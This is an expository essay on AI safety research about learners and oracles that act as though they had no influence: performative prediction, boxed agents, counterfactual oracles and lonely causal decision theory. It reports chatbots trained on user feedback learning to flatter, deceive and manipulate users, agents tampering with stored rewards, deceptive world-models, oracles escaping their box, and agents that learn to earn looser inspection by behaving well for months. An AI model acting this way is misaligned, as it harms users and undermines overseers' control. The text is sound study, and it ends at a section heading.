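These experiments are old and their learners are tiny, such as a prisoner's dilemma policy with a single parameter. But they show that a learner can stop behaving as though it had no influence even when its designers change neither the task nor the score. If a safety design relies on a model behaving as though it had no influence, its designers need to examine every process that determines which version of the model survives, including their own decisions about which version to release.

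### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Researchers now study a closely related problem called performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) traces the name to a 2020 paper. A forecast is performative if making it changes the outcome. For example, a navigation app can congest a road by predicting that it will be clear.

Suppose a lender charges people more if it expects them to default, and the higher charges cause more defaults. In one group of borrowers, the default rate is 10% plus half the rate the lender predicts. If the lender starts by predicting 0%, it observes 10%. It retrains and predicts 10%, but observes 15%. It then predicts 15% and observes 17.5%. Its predictions approach 20%, where the prediction and the outcome agree.

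Such a model is called performatively stable, meaning it is the best model for the data it produces. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the conditions under which retraining leads to a stable model. The error must be strongly convex in the model's parameters, which means it curves upwards at a rate of at least γ. The slope of the error must change by at most β per unit of change in the data, and the data must shift by at most ε per unit of change in the model. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most that ratio, which is ½ for the lender.

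At the stable point, the lender's forecast is exactly right, so new data don't change it. A world in which 20% of these people default regardless of the forecast would produce the same data. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove more generally, in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, that if a predictor always gives the same forecast for the same features, a model that ignores the forecast's influence can fit the data as well as the true one. Recording the forecasts does not help by itself, because borrowers with the same features always receive the same forecast.

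Randomising the forecasts solves the problem for the range of forecasts it covers, as it did for smoking. The lender would have to set people's interest rates partly at random, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulations are an obstacle to this. If the forecast only says "high risk" or "low risk", the lender could instead compare people just above and just below the cut-off. This gives the effect near the cut-off, and extending it to everyone requires assuming that the forecast's effect simply adds to the effect of a person's other features.

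The lender might also look back at its retraining, when its forecasts did vary, but default rates change for other reasons too. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) calls changes caused by the model "performative drift" and all others "intrinsic drift", and points out that both can occur in the same data. If defaults rise during a recession just as the lender's forecasts change, the lender cannot conclude from the timing alone that its forecasts caused the rise.

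### When being wrong scores better

The stable forecast is accurate, but it need not have the smallest error after deployment. In a second group of borrowers, the default rate is 40% plus half of the predicted rate, so retraining leads to a prediction of 80%. The table compares the stable forecasts with those that minimise the average squared error once people have reacted, counting a default as 1 and a repaid loan as 0.

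| Group | Forecast | Default rate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk, stable | 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Lower risk, smallest error | 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| Higher risk, stable | 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| Higher risk, smallest error | 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The forecasts with the smallest error are both wrong by ten percentage points. They score better because they push the default rate towards 0% or 100%, where individual outcomes are easier to predict. This helps the lower-risk borrowers and harms the higher-risk ones.

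Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering and distinguish it from learning, which means fitting the data as they currently are. They split a new model's error after deployment into two parts:

```
error after deployment = error on current data
                       + change in error caused by deploying the model
```

A lender that only retrains its model reduces the first part. If it tries several models on real customers and keeps the one with the smallest error, it selects on both parts, as the outer loop did. This can happen even if no model represents the effect of its forecasts.

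Good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster lacks influence. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasts can shape outcomes and remain perfectly calibrated while explaining none of the variation in those outcomes.

### Evidence from recommenders and chatbots

A large field experiment shows how a recommender's own choices limit what it learns. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it gave randomly chosen users a better chance of seeing videos in which celebrities told them to go to bed. Their late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and their overall use by 2.18%. Their use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

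Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had shown some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it, much like the agent that never pressed its lever. The campaign forced the recommender to explore, and it learned from the users' responses. If that explanation is right, it mostly learned about tastes that people already had. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a recommender shapes its own training data, but weak evidence that recommenders change people's tastes to make them easier to predict.

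Companies also run outer loops. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. It started to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, the company tried the model on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, preferences and usage. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it liked it.

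That decision selected a model by its effects on people, but it doesn't show that the model gained by changing them. Flattery can earn an immediate thumbs-up even if it has no effect on later conversations. Return rates give more weight to lasting effects because they depend on how earlier conversations affected people. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI optimised the chatbot to increase interaction rates.

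Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one task, a user asked whether to do something harmful, such as trying a drug, and then acted on the answer. The simulation gave users who went ahead a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. The training itself rewarded this influence, so no outer loop was needed to reveal it. The researchers call this set-up unrealistic.

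In a simulated therapy task, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users and give them that encouragement, while it treated everyone else properly. Its scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity did not change after this training. Filtering the training data helped in some tasks, but a booking assistant that could no longer lie about failed bookings learned to talk users out of booking.

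Williams and colleagues trained models on conversations of up to ten turns and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two turns, although longer conversations should give a model more opportunity to benefit from changing the user. They attribute the lack of an increase to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence about what a better training method would do.

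Real people may also reward agreement less than simulated ones. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human judgments. People preferred the more agreeable of two responses somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this preference concerned cases where agreeing was appropriate. They also found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. If a chatbot builds such profiles from its own conversations, its earlier answers could affect its later ones, but the study used fixed profiles and did not test this.

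### Influence through the policy

So far the world has responded to what a learner did, but people can also respond to what it usually does. Suppose a program runs a fruit stall. Each morning it buys good fruit, or saves $5 by buying bad fruit. One customer passes each day and cannot judge the fruit before buying it, so relies on the stall's reputation. If the stall sells good fruit on a fraction p of days, the customer spends $10 with probability p.

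To find out whether quality affects sales, the program tosses a coin each morning to choose between good and bad fruit. Customers buy on half of the good-fruit days and half of the bad-fruit days, so the effect of today's fruit on today's sale is zero. With enough days, an equivalence test would pass at any margin. The program concludes that it can save $5 a day without losing sales.

| Share of good-fruit days | Chance of a sale | Earnings with good fruit | Earnings with bad fruit | Average earnings |
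|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | $0 | $5 | $5 |
| 50% | 50% | $5 | $10 | $7.50 |
| 100% | 100% | $10 | $15 | $10 |

In every row, bad fruit earns $5 more than good fruit. But when the program acts on this and always buys bad fruit, it moves to the top row, and its average earnings fall from $7.50 to $5. The experiment measured the effect of a single action under a fixed policy, but the program used the result to change its policy.

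Sometimes a single action has an effect that is delayed and spread over many sales. If the stall's reputation is its record over the last 1,000 days, one day of good fruit raises the chance of each of the next 1,000 sales by 0.1 percentage points. That adds up to $10, twice what bad fruit saves, but detecting the change in any one sale would take over five million trials per action. If customers instead read the program's code, no single action has any effect on sales, immediate or delayed.

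The program would do better to randomise its policy, for example by running several stalls with different shares of good fruit. This works only if customers judge each stall separately. If they judge every stall by the average across all stalls, the company can try only one policy at a time.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) use the payoffs in this table for a version of Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects you to leave a second box, containing $1,000, untouched. Taking both boxes always gains you an extra $1,000, but if the predictor expected you to take both, the closed box is empty. Bell and colleagues call a decision problem Newcomblike if its rewards or next states depend directly on the agent's policy.

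Their practical example is a self-driving car that drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so careful driving appears to prevent accidents while making journeys only slightly longer. If the cars then switch to always driving carefully, other drivers may cut in front of them more often once they know this. Journeys then take much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

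Bell and colleagues study learners that, like Q-learning, estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. They call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes is the best one available while that policy is in force. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, and its estimates are accurate in the limit, the policy must be ratifiable. At the fruit stall, the only ratifiable policy is to buy bad fruit every day, which earns less on average than any other policy. Accurate estimates don't prevent this, because they measure the value of each action under the current policy, not under a different one.

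The learner may also never settle on a policy. In one problem from Bell and colleagues, Death goes to whichever city he expects a traveller to choose, and the traveller's best policy is to toss a fair coin. A learner that nearly always picks the action with the higher estimate cannot settle on that policy, so it keeps switching which city it favours. A softmax learner, which chooses more evenly between actions of similar value, did settle on the best policy in simulations of a related problem if its randomness declined slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions in which a softmax learner almost surely never settles.

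Exploration helped the agent with the lever, but it can do harm here. The theorem about ratifiable policies assumes that the learner has accurate estimates even for actions it has stopped taking. Without that assumption, the learner can settle on any policy that always takes the same action. A stall that starts by selling good fruit and never tries selling bad fruit can keep earning $10 a day, whereas one that keeps experimenting will discover the extra $5 from bad fruit and may ruin its reputation.

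Bell and colleagues mention estimating the value of whole policies as a possible alternative. At the fruit stall, average earnings are 5 + 5p dollars, so a learner could discover the benefit of a good reputation by trying a few values of p. It would also discover influence that a designer may have hoped it would overlook. Suppose people decide each week how closely to inspect an AI system's work, based on how often it has made mistakes. The system would find no effect on that week's inspections by varying its behaviour on single tasks, but by comparing whole policies it would find that months of good behaviour lead people to check less.

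## A boxed agent meant to learn that the outside world cannot raise its reward

A system can benefit from discovering how its record affects inspections only if its score covers many weeks. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes an agent whose score covers a single session in a sealed room, so that nothing it causes outside can raise that score. The agent is called BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, and *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) develops it further. Like AIXI, BoMAI is a mathematical construction that no real computer could run.

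BoMAI is meant to improve on an agent called AIXI. "Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" argues that if AIXI could take control of whatever supplies its reward, it would work out how and do it. BoMAI is supposed to learn that such control would gain it nothing.

### Why outside events cannot raise the reward

The agent prints text on a screen. An operator in the room reads it, types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. This repeats for a fixed number of steps, which make up an episode. The agent chooses its actions to maximise its total reward for the current episode only. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent receives zero for every remaining step.

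Suppose an episode has ten steps, and the operator gives a reward of 0.8 for each of the first six and then leaves. The agent's total is 4.8. Whatever the operator does outside comes too late to change that total, provided nothing leaves the room while the door is closed. If the operator had stayed and kept giving 0.8, the total would have been 8, so the agent loses reward by sending the operator out.

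```
within an episode:    action → room → reward
between episodes:     room ↔ outside world
```

People would run the agent for its advice, which the operator takes out of the room, so the agent still influences the outside world. But no path leads from its actions through the outside world and back to the same episode's reward, so in the terms of Everitt and colleagues it has no incentive to control that world. The agent therefore needs to believe only that nothing outside can change its reward for the current episode, not that it cannot affect anything outside.

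An agent that correctly believes the outside world cannot raise its reward can still give bad advice. In the comments on Cohen's forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Wei Dai imagined an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If they do, the agent will say no, because an operator who leaves for the hospital stops giving reward.

### How the agent learns about its situation

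The room makes outside events useless to the agent, but Cohen and colleagues point out that the agent must also believe this. They note that it has to learn its model of the world from what it observes, since it does not start with true beliefs.

A world-model here is a program that takes everything that has happened so far and the next action, and gives a probability for each possible observation and reward. The agent assigns every model a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, as AIXI does. At the start of each episode, it picks the model with the largest posterior weight and plans as if that model were true, so even a model with almost the same weight has no effect on the plan.

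An agent that only followed its own plans might never test some of its beliefs, like the agent that stopped pressing the lever. So in some episodes a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses all the actions. The probability of this is

min(1, η × expected information gain),

where η is a constant and the information gain measures how much the agent expects a mentor's episode to change its beliefs about the world and about the mentor. Cohen explains in the comments why the agent doesn't design its own experiments. A sufficiently curious agent would want to try killing everyone, just to check that this doesn't happen to produce a high reward.

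The agent starts with finite uncertainty, so it can gain only a finite amount of information. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the squares of the exploration probabilities have a finite expected sum. The mentor's share of episodes therefore shrinks to zero, though the mentor may always have to be available. For example, if the exploration probability were 1/i in episode i, the squares would add up to about 1.64, but the mentor would still control about 14 of the first million episodes on average and would keep returning forever, though less and less often.

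They then prove that the chosen model's predictions converge to the truth. With probability 1, the model's error in predicting the probability of any possible course of the next episode goes to zero, both when the mentor acts and when the agent follows its own plan. The agent therefore eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The proofs assume that the agent considers the true environment and the mentor's true policy among its possibilities. To make that plausible, the agent has to consider an enormous range of programs, including one that simulates the whole world.

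These theorems establish on-policy accuracy, which means correctly predicting what follows the actions that the agent and its mentor actually take. They do not cover actions that neither would take.

### Two models that fit every observation

The gap matters because the operator's reward ends up as a number in the computer's memory, and someone could later change that number. Cohen and colleagues compare two kinds of model. In a given-reward model, the reward is the number the operator enters. In a stored-reward model, it is the number in the computer's memory, so a later change to that number changes the reward.

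| Operator enters | Later change to memory | Reward in given-reward model | Reward in stored-reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | none | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | someone changes it to 1 | 0.4 | 1 |

As long as nobody touches the memory, only the case in the first row occurs, and the two models predict it equally well. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged. If the stored-reward model is twice as probable before the first episode, it is still twice as probable after a million, and the agent prefers it every time.

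Under the stored-reward model, what happens after the operator leaves can raise the reward for the episode that has just ended. An agent that plans with this model has a reason to influence the outside world, even though the room is exactly as intended and every prediction the agent has tested was right. Cohen and colleagues conclude that "nice" properties of a causal diagram do not guarantee that an agent in that situation behaves nicely.

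An experiment that changed the memory would be dangerous, and it might also teach the agent the wrong lesson, because the agent learns from its stored history. If someone changed a stored 0.4 to 1, the history would show a reward of 1, as the stored-reward model predicted. The safety theorem excludes this case by assuming that nobody has tampered with the computer.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), which Cohen and Hutter wrote with Osborne, describes a more general form of the problem. In its example, an agent receives a large reward when people are satisfied with something in the world. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that".

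### A penalty on memory

Since observations cannot distinguish the two models, Cohen and colleagues try to separate them through the prior. They represent each world-model as a Turing machine, an idealised computer, that alternates between two phases. During an episode, it reads the agent's actions and produces observations and rewards, using at most ℓ cells of working memory. Between episodes, it has unlimited memory but cannot produce any output.

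A given-reward model fits this arrangement well. During the episode it only has to track the room and can treat the outside world as frozen. After the episode, it can use the unlimited memory to work out what happened outside in the meantime. A stored-reward model has to output the reward before the episode ends, so it must predict later outside events within the limited memory.

The prior penalises models for the memory they use during an episode:

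```
memory        =  ℓ + log₂ S
prior weight  ∝  β^memory / (S² × N)
```

Here β is a number between 0 and 1, S is the machine's number of internal states, and N is the number of different machines with that many states. The log₂ S term is needed because a machine with twice as many states can store one extra bit without using another cell.

If β is ½ and a stored-reward model needs ten more cells than an otherwise similar given-reward model, its prior weight is 1,024 times smaller. The observations never change that ratio, so the given-reward model keeps the higher weight. But the prior also favours machines with fewer states. If the stored-reward model's simplicity gave it an advantage of 2¹⁰⁰, the penalty for ten extra cells would outweigh that advantage only if β were below about 0.001.

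A very small β slows down learning. Suppose the true model needs 1,000 more cells than a crude one, and each episode's evidence doubles the odds in favour of the true model. With β at ½, the true model catches up after 1,000 episodes. With β at 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, it catches up after 10,000 episodes, and in the meantime the agent may plan with the crude model.

### The assumption and the theorem

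Whether the penalty works depends on which models need more memory. Cohen and colleagues make this an explicit assumption, which uses two definitions.

A model is *ε-accurate on-policy after episode i* if, under the agent's policy, the probability it gives to any future event is within ε of the true probability. This standard is demanding because it covers the whole future, not just the next episode.

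A model is *benign* if its rewards match some feature of the real world under every possible sequence of actions, and the current episode's actions do not affect that feature through the outside world. For example, a model is benign if its rewards match what the operator enters, but not if they match a number that someone might change after the episode, or match no real feature.

The assumption, called Space Requirements, is then:

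```
For sufficiently small ε, with probability 1, for every episode i:
any world-model that is not benign, and that is ε-accurate
on-policy after i, uses more memory than the true model.
```

From this they prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually plans only with benign models approaches 1. The chosen model eventually becomes ε-accurate and, if β is small enough, very probably uses no more memory than the true model. An accurate model that was not benign would use more memory than the true model, so in that case the chosen model must be benign.

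The theorem therefore ensures that the agent correctly believes untried actions cannot raise its reward through the outside world, but its other beliefs about those actions can still be wrong. In the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, one critic described a model that is right about every action the mentor might take but predicts zero reward for nearly all others. The agent would avoid those other actions, so it might keep this model forever. Cohen replied that the model is benign unless the rewards it predicts for actions depend on their effects on the outside world, in which case his assumption excludes it.

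### What supports the assumption

The argument for the assumption is that tracking both the room and the outside world should take more memory than tracking the room alone. Cohen and colleagues also looked for evidence in OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks with a public leaderboard. For each of ten tasks, they took the neural-network agents that scored above the median and found the one with the smallest network, measured by its widest hidden layer. They compared this width with the number of variables that describe the task's state. Six of the ten tasks show the pattern and its exceptions:

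| Task | State variables | Widest layer |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 64 |
| Lunar Lander, continuous controls | 8 | 128 |
| Bipedal Walker | 24 | 400 |
| Bipedal Walker, hard version | 24 | 1,600 |

Across all ten tasks, the rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.9, so larger environments did go with larger networks. But difficulty may explain much of the pattern, because the two Bipedal Walker tasks have the same number of variables and the hard one took a network four times as wide. The assumption is also about prediction, and an agent needs to know less to act well than to predict everything that will happen.

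Cohen and colleagues do not claim to settle the matter. They suggest comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it, which would more closely match the comparison between the room alone and the room plus the world. Even a clear result from that test would show only what usually happens. The assumption covers every accurate model that is not benign, so a single exception that used little memory could make the proof fail, and nobody can examine all possible programs to rule one out.

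One exchange in the comments suggests where such an exception might come from, though it concerns an earlier draft that penalised computing time instead of memory. A commenter called Joe and then David Krueger pointed out that the agent needs to predict the operator, who will think about the outside world before giving a reward. For example, an operator judging a plan for a factory imagines how the factory would turn out. A model might predict the operator's judgement by simulating the factory, and it would then already have done some of the computation needed to make the reward depend on the factory itself.

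Cohen replied that the simulation would not be perfectly useful for predicting the operator, because a shorter computation could do the same job. He acknowledged that there was more to discuss when the models are only approximate. The objection seems to apply to memory too. Any model that predicts the operator well has to use memory to represent the operator's picture of the factory. If the model can use the same simulation for the real factory, making the reward depend on the factory may take very little extra memory. The assumption might still hold, because the operator's picture will be wrong in places and an accurate model has to store the differences. But the general argument that modeling more of the world takes more memory isn't enough to show that it does.

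### What can happen before the limit

The theorem gives no number of episodes after which the agent is safe. When Wei Dai asked for a concrete bound, Cohen did not have one. Another commenter noted that the theorem allows a bad model to cause trouble any finite number of times. A guarantee about the distant future is not enough if one bad episode could do permanent damage.

The memory penalty helps from the beginning. Suppose the prior favours the true model by a million to one over all the models that use more memory combined. The agent would choose one of those models only if the evidence favoured it over the true model by at least a million to one. By a standard result in probability, the chance that this ever happens is at most one in a million, so the agent will almost certainly never plan with a model that uses more memory than the true one.

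The remaining danger comes from models that use little memory and are not yet accurate, because the assumption does not restrict them. For example, a model might predict a high reward for a message because of a crude guess about what the operator will do with it afterwards. Cohen similarly says that, from some point on, the agent in the draft "has to be confused to be dangerous". He had considered letting the mentor control all of the early episodes. That could continue until the penalty had eliminated the slow models, but the agent's predictions would also take longer to become accurate for its own actions, presumably because it learns little about the results of its own plans while someone else is acting.

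Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent will be safe much sooner than the theorem guarantees. The agent will quickly learn from experience that opening the door early means no more reward for that episode, and the mentor can demonstrate this repeatedly. They expect the agent to learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never sees directly, to make elaborate plans there.

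That is plausible for simple plans, but the demonstrations do not help the agent choose between the given-reward and stored-reward models. Both predict zeros for the remaining steps after the door opens. They differ only in whether a later change to the stored numbers would count, and the mentor never demonstrates such a change.

Dai also suggested that a model might predict well for a long time and then stop. A short program might simulate intelligent beings who learn to predict the operator, make accurate predictions until the agent relies on their model, and then make false ones to steer it. The model would lose weight once its predictions failed, but the agent would already have acted on them. Cohen answered that a program that only predicts well should be shorter and faster than one that also contains a plan to deceive. Paul Christiano disagreed, arguing that a program that reasons can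 discover efficient shortcuts that would take many more bits to write out directly. At one point Cohen put the chance that such models would dominate under the draft's prior at perhaps one in five, and conceded that this was very high. The published version uses a different prior, but its assumption about memory does not rule out such a model before the agent's predictions become permanently accurate.

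Christiano also questioned whether the theorem needed any special treatment of memory. If the agent acts on a false belief that changing the stored reward will raise its reward, its prediction fails and the false model loses weight. This can happen only finitely often, so the agent must eventually stop. Suppose the stored-reward model starts a million times as probable as its rival and predicts that each attempt has a 90% chance of success. If the rival predicts certain failure, each failed attempt divides the odds by ten, and the two models are equally probable after six failures.

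Cohen replied that this would be trial and error with unsafe actions. He wanted the agent's beliefs about such actions to become benign "without ever being tested". Christiano's argument also works only if the attempts fail and leave the agent's records intact. A successful change to the memory would count as evidence for the stored-reward model. The penalty on memory is meant to make those six attempts unnecessary. If the assumption about memory is false, the agent may have to make them, and the theorem offers no protection if one succeeds.

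## Oracles and planners that reason as if they had no influence

BoMAI has to learn that the outside world cannot raise its reward. Designers of other systems instead build the lack of influence into the score, or into the model the system uses for planning, so that the system can know about its influence and still choose as if it had none.

### A forecast that counts only if nobody reads it

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Its answers still influence people, and a forecast can come true because people believe it, as in performative prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle" that has no reason to exploit this. Each question goes through four steps:

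1. The oracle records its answer.
2. A random device erases a small share of answers before anyone reads them.
3. If the device erases the answer, an automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it.
4. If the device spares the answer, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read what it wrote.

The reward is therefore

reward = I × S(F, o),

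where o is the answer, F is the outcome, I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)². Under this rule, the best answer is the expected outcome. Since only erased answers count, the oracle does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads its answer.

In a simulation by Armstrong and O'Rourke, publishing a forecast changes a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. The table applies the same formula to a hypothetical share price that would reach $60 if nobody saw a forecast, with the device erasing 1% of answers. It shows the average squared error per question that counts against the oracle.

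| Forecast | Price if erased | Price if read | Penalty if only erased answers count | Penalty if all answers count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $60 | $78 | 0 | 321 |
| $105 | $60 | $105 | 20 | 20 |

If every answer counted toward its score, the oracle would do best by forecasting about $102, which would push the price up to about $103. With the counterfactual design, it does best by forecasting $60, even though people read 99% of its answers.

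The forecast of $60 is wrong whenever people read it. In the simulation, a small neural network learned to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones, because publishing a forecast that would otherwise have been correct raised the profit by 30%. Readers learn what would have happened without the forecast and must work out the effect of publication themselves. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, suggests also asking for a prediction that doesn't assume erasure, and using the gap between the two predictions to measure how manipulative a forecast could be. In the $60 example, the gap is $45.

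Learning is also slow, since 1,000 scored answers take about 100,000 questions.

### What the erasure has to guarantee

The design works only if the oracle's answer affects neither the chance of an erasure nor, after an erasure, the outcome and the score. Armstrong and O'Rourke write the part about the outcome as

E(F | erased, o) = E(F | erased) for every answer o.

If the answer could affect the erasure, the oracle would have a reason to interfere with the device. Under the penalties in the table, a published answer gets no penalty and an erased one is penalized unless it is perfect, so an oracle that could jam the device would gain by doing so. If the operators gave positive points for good forecasts, it would gain by causing erasures. It would also be a problem if the oracle could predict the device, because it would know which answers count and have no reason to answer the other questions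 truthfully.

A physical source of randomness, such as radioactive decay, is therefore safer than a computer's random-number generator, and the draw should come after the oracle has recorded its answer. If the oracle can't affect the device, it has no influence over the erasure, so nothing it learns can disprove that assumption. It may know that a published forecast of $105 would come true, but it still loses 20 points on average by giving one. A learned belief that it has no influence offers less protection, because an agent that has failed to notice its influence may notice it later.

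The operators must rely on security to keep the answer from affecting the outcome or the score. Nobody may see an erased answer, and the program that scores it must be impossible to manipulate. The operators could test for leaks by replacing erased answers at random and checking whether the outcomes change. But the theorem of Fawkes and colleagues suggests that such a test could bound the average leak without ruling out that a rare answer leaks.

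The design removes the oracle's reason to write a harmful answer, but it doesn't prevent the harm if the oracle writes one by accident, because people will probably read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design limits the oracle's influence by restricting it to a short list of answers that the operators consider safe. This can still fail when answers combine. For example, two oracles may each give a harmless half of a dangerous message.

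### Second oracles and repeated questions

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. Suppose two counterfactual oracles forecast the share price, each with its own 1% erasure device, and people act on whichever forecast they can see. If the device erases the first oracle's answer, people almost always read the second's. So the first oracle should predict the price that follows the second's forecast, and the second should do the same for the first. If both give the same forecast x, it must satisfy

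x = 0.99 × (42 + 0.6x) + 0.01 × 60,

which gives about $104. Both oracles are following the design correctly, and yet the self-confirming forecast is almost fully back.

In a forum post on how oracles might generalise from their training, Rubi and Johannes describe the same problem for two companies whose oracles forecast semiconductor prices. They add that the problem also arises with a single oracle if its users repeat or rephrase a question after losing the answer. People then tend to get the erased answer through its replacement, so the oracle trains on a world that its own forecasts have influenced.

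One draw of the device could cover a group of related questions and every oracle that receives them. Armstrong and O'Rourke's scoring already allows one erasure to cover several questions. But users would sometimes get no forecast on a subject, and rival companies would have to share a device.

Erasures can also be expensive because someone has to find the right answer. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, the operators must test it after an erasure even though nobody has read the oracle's answer. Otherwise the automatic system has no result to score that answer against.

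### What training leaves undetermined

An oracle trained only on historical data has no examples of its own forecasts affecting an outcome. Rubi and Johannes point out that several rules could then fit the data equally well, including one that predicts what would happen if nobody read the forecast and another that predicts what will happen once people read it. Both rules give the same answers on old share prices, but on a live question they give $60 and $105.

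Live erasures do favour an oracle that answers as if it had no influence. Because the device draws only after the oracle has answered, the scored questions are a random sample of all the questions, and an oracle that answers $105 loses points. This works for any single question, but the oracle might also accept a worse score on one question to affect which questions people ask later. The erasures don't prevent this, so Rubi and Johannes think an oracle probably also needs to be myopic, which means choosing each answer only for that answer's score. They think ordinary training could plausibly produce myopia, but don't know how to make it more likely. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, selection among learners made some of them act on delayed effects that their own training ignored, which is a reason to doubt that ordinary training will produce myopia.

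Other imagined worlds avoid the problem of second oracles but are harder to train for. An oracle could predict a world in which nobody can build oracles, but no random device can produce examples of that world, and it would differ so much from ours that the forecasts would often be useless. Rubi and Johannes also suggest having the oracle predict what would happen if people read a simple substitute forecast instead of its own. If the substitute always gives last month's price of $50, the oracle should answer 42 + 0.6 × 50 = $72. That answer accounts for people reading forecasts, but doesn't let the oracle choose between self-confirming ones.

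### An oracle with a false belief

The counterfactual oracle can have a completely accurate model of the world. *Epiphenomenal Oracles Ignore Holes in the Box* (SilentCal, 2018) instead proposes an oracle that is falsely certain that none of its actions affect the world it observes or its own internal state. This oracle writes correct answers because it values doing so, and it sees no point in trying to escape because it expects every attempt to fail.

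SilentCal imagines that this oracle needs more computing power and accidentally takes over computers around the world, which send it the result it wanted. The oracle cannot conclude that it caused this, so the best remaining explanation is that a physical AI just like it exists and did the work. It may therefore learn exactly how such an AI could break out while still believing that the same steps would be useless for itself.

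No evidence can change a probability of zero, so the belief is more stable than one based on a thousand uneventful trials. But the oracle's false picture is now very close to the truth, and small design faults could lead it to use its influence anyway. SilentCal worries that the oracle might reason that it should do whatever its physical twin ought to do, or that it might build a helper program that tries random actions and repeats whatever works, which would exploit the influence without needing to believe in it.

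SilentCal would alter the oracle's beliefs because erasures protect only against harmful answers, not against a system that escapes while working out its answer, for example through a flaw in its computer. SilentCal does not expect the false belief to prevent self-confirming forecasts, and would add a separate safeguard for those.

Rubi and Johannes would prefer, in principle, an oracle that doesn't know it exists, because it couldn't plan to use its influence. But they think it would be hard to build, since the oracle might infer its existence from something as simple as the fact that machines can make predictions. This difficulty seems decisive for a capable system, because anything it learns about computers, forecasts and people could be evidence that it exists, and hiding that evidence would make it worse at forecasting. Scoring only erased answers doesn't depend on keeping the oracle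 ignorant of its existence.

### Cutting the links to other agents

Lonely causal decision theory (LCDT) changes how an agent chooses actions rather than how it is scored. An agent using ordinary causal decision theory chooses the action whose effects have the highest expected score. An LCDT agent does the same, but first deletes from its causal model every arrow through which its action would affect a decision by another agent or by its own future self.

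Suppose an AI system must report on a product it has designed, and a manager then decides whether to approve the product. The system gets 10 points for approval. An honest report leads to approval 30% of the time and a misleading one 90% of the time, but the misleading report takes extra work that costs the system 1 point. The diagram has three nodes:

```
before the cut:   report → approval → score
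                  report ───────────→ score

after the cut:    report   approval → score
                  report ───────────→ score
```

The agent goes through these steps:

1. It marks the approval as another agent's decision.
2. It deletes the arrow from the report to the approval.
3. It gives the approval a fixed probability, based on how likely it thought each report was beforehand. If it thought them equally likely, this is ½ × 30% + ½ × 90% = 60%.
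4. It works out the expected score of each report and chooses the higher one.

| Report | Expected score without the cut | Expected score with the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3 | 6 |
| Misleading | 8 | 5 |

The system misleads the manager without the cut, but with the cut it would gain nothing for the effort. The agent's initial expectation about its own report doesn't affect the choice here, because it raises or lowers both scores by the same amount.

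The cut does not make the agent honest. If the honest report took extra work, the LCDT agent would write the misleading one to save a point. But it would make no effort to hide this, since it sees no benefit in changing what the manager thinks. The theory's proponents want this property because an agent that cannot aim to deceive its overseers should show its faults in training, where the overseers can correct them. This helps as long as training brings out the faults and the damage they do there is tolerable.

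### Objections to the cut

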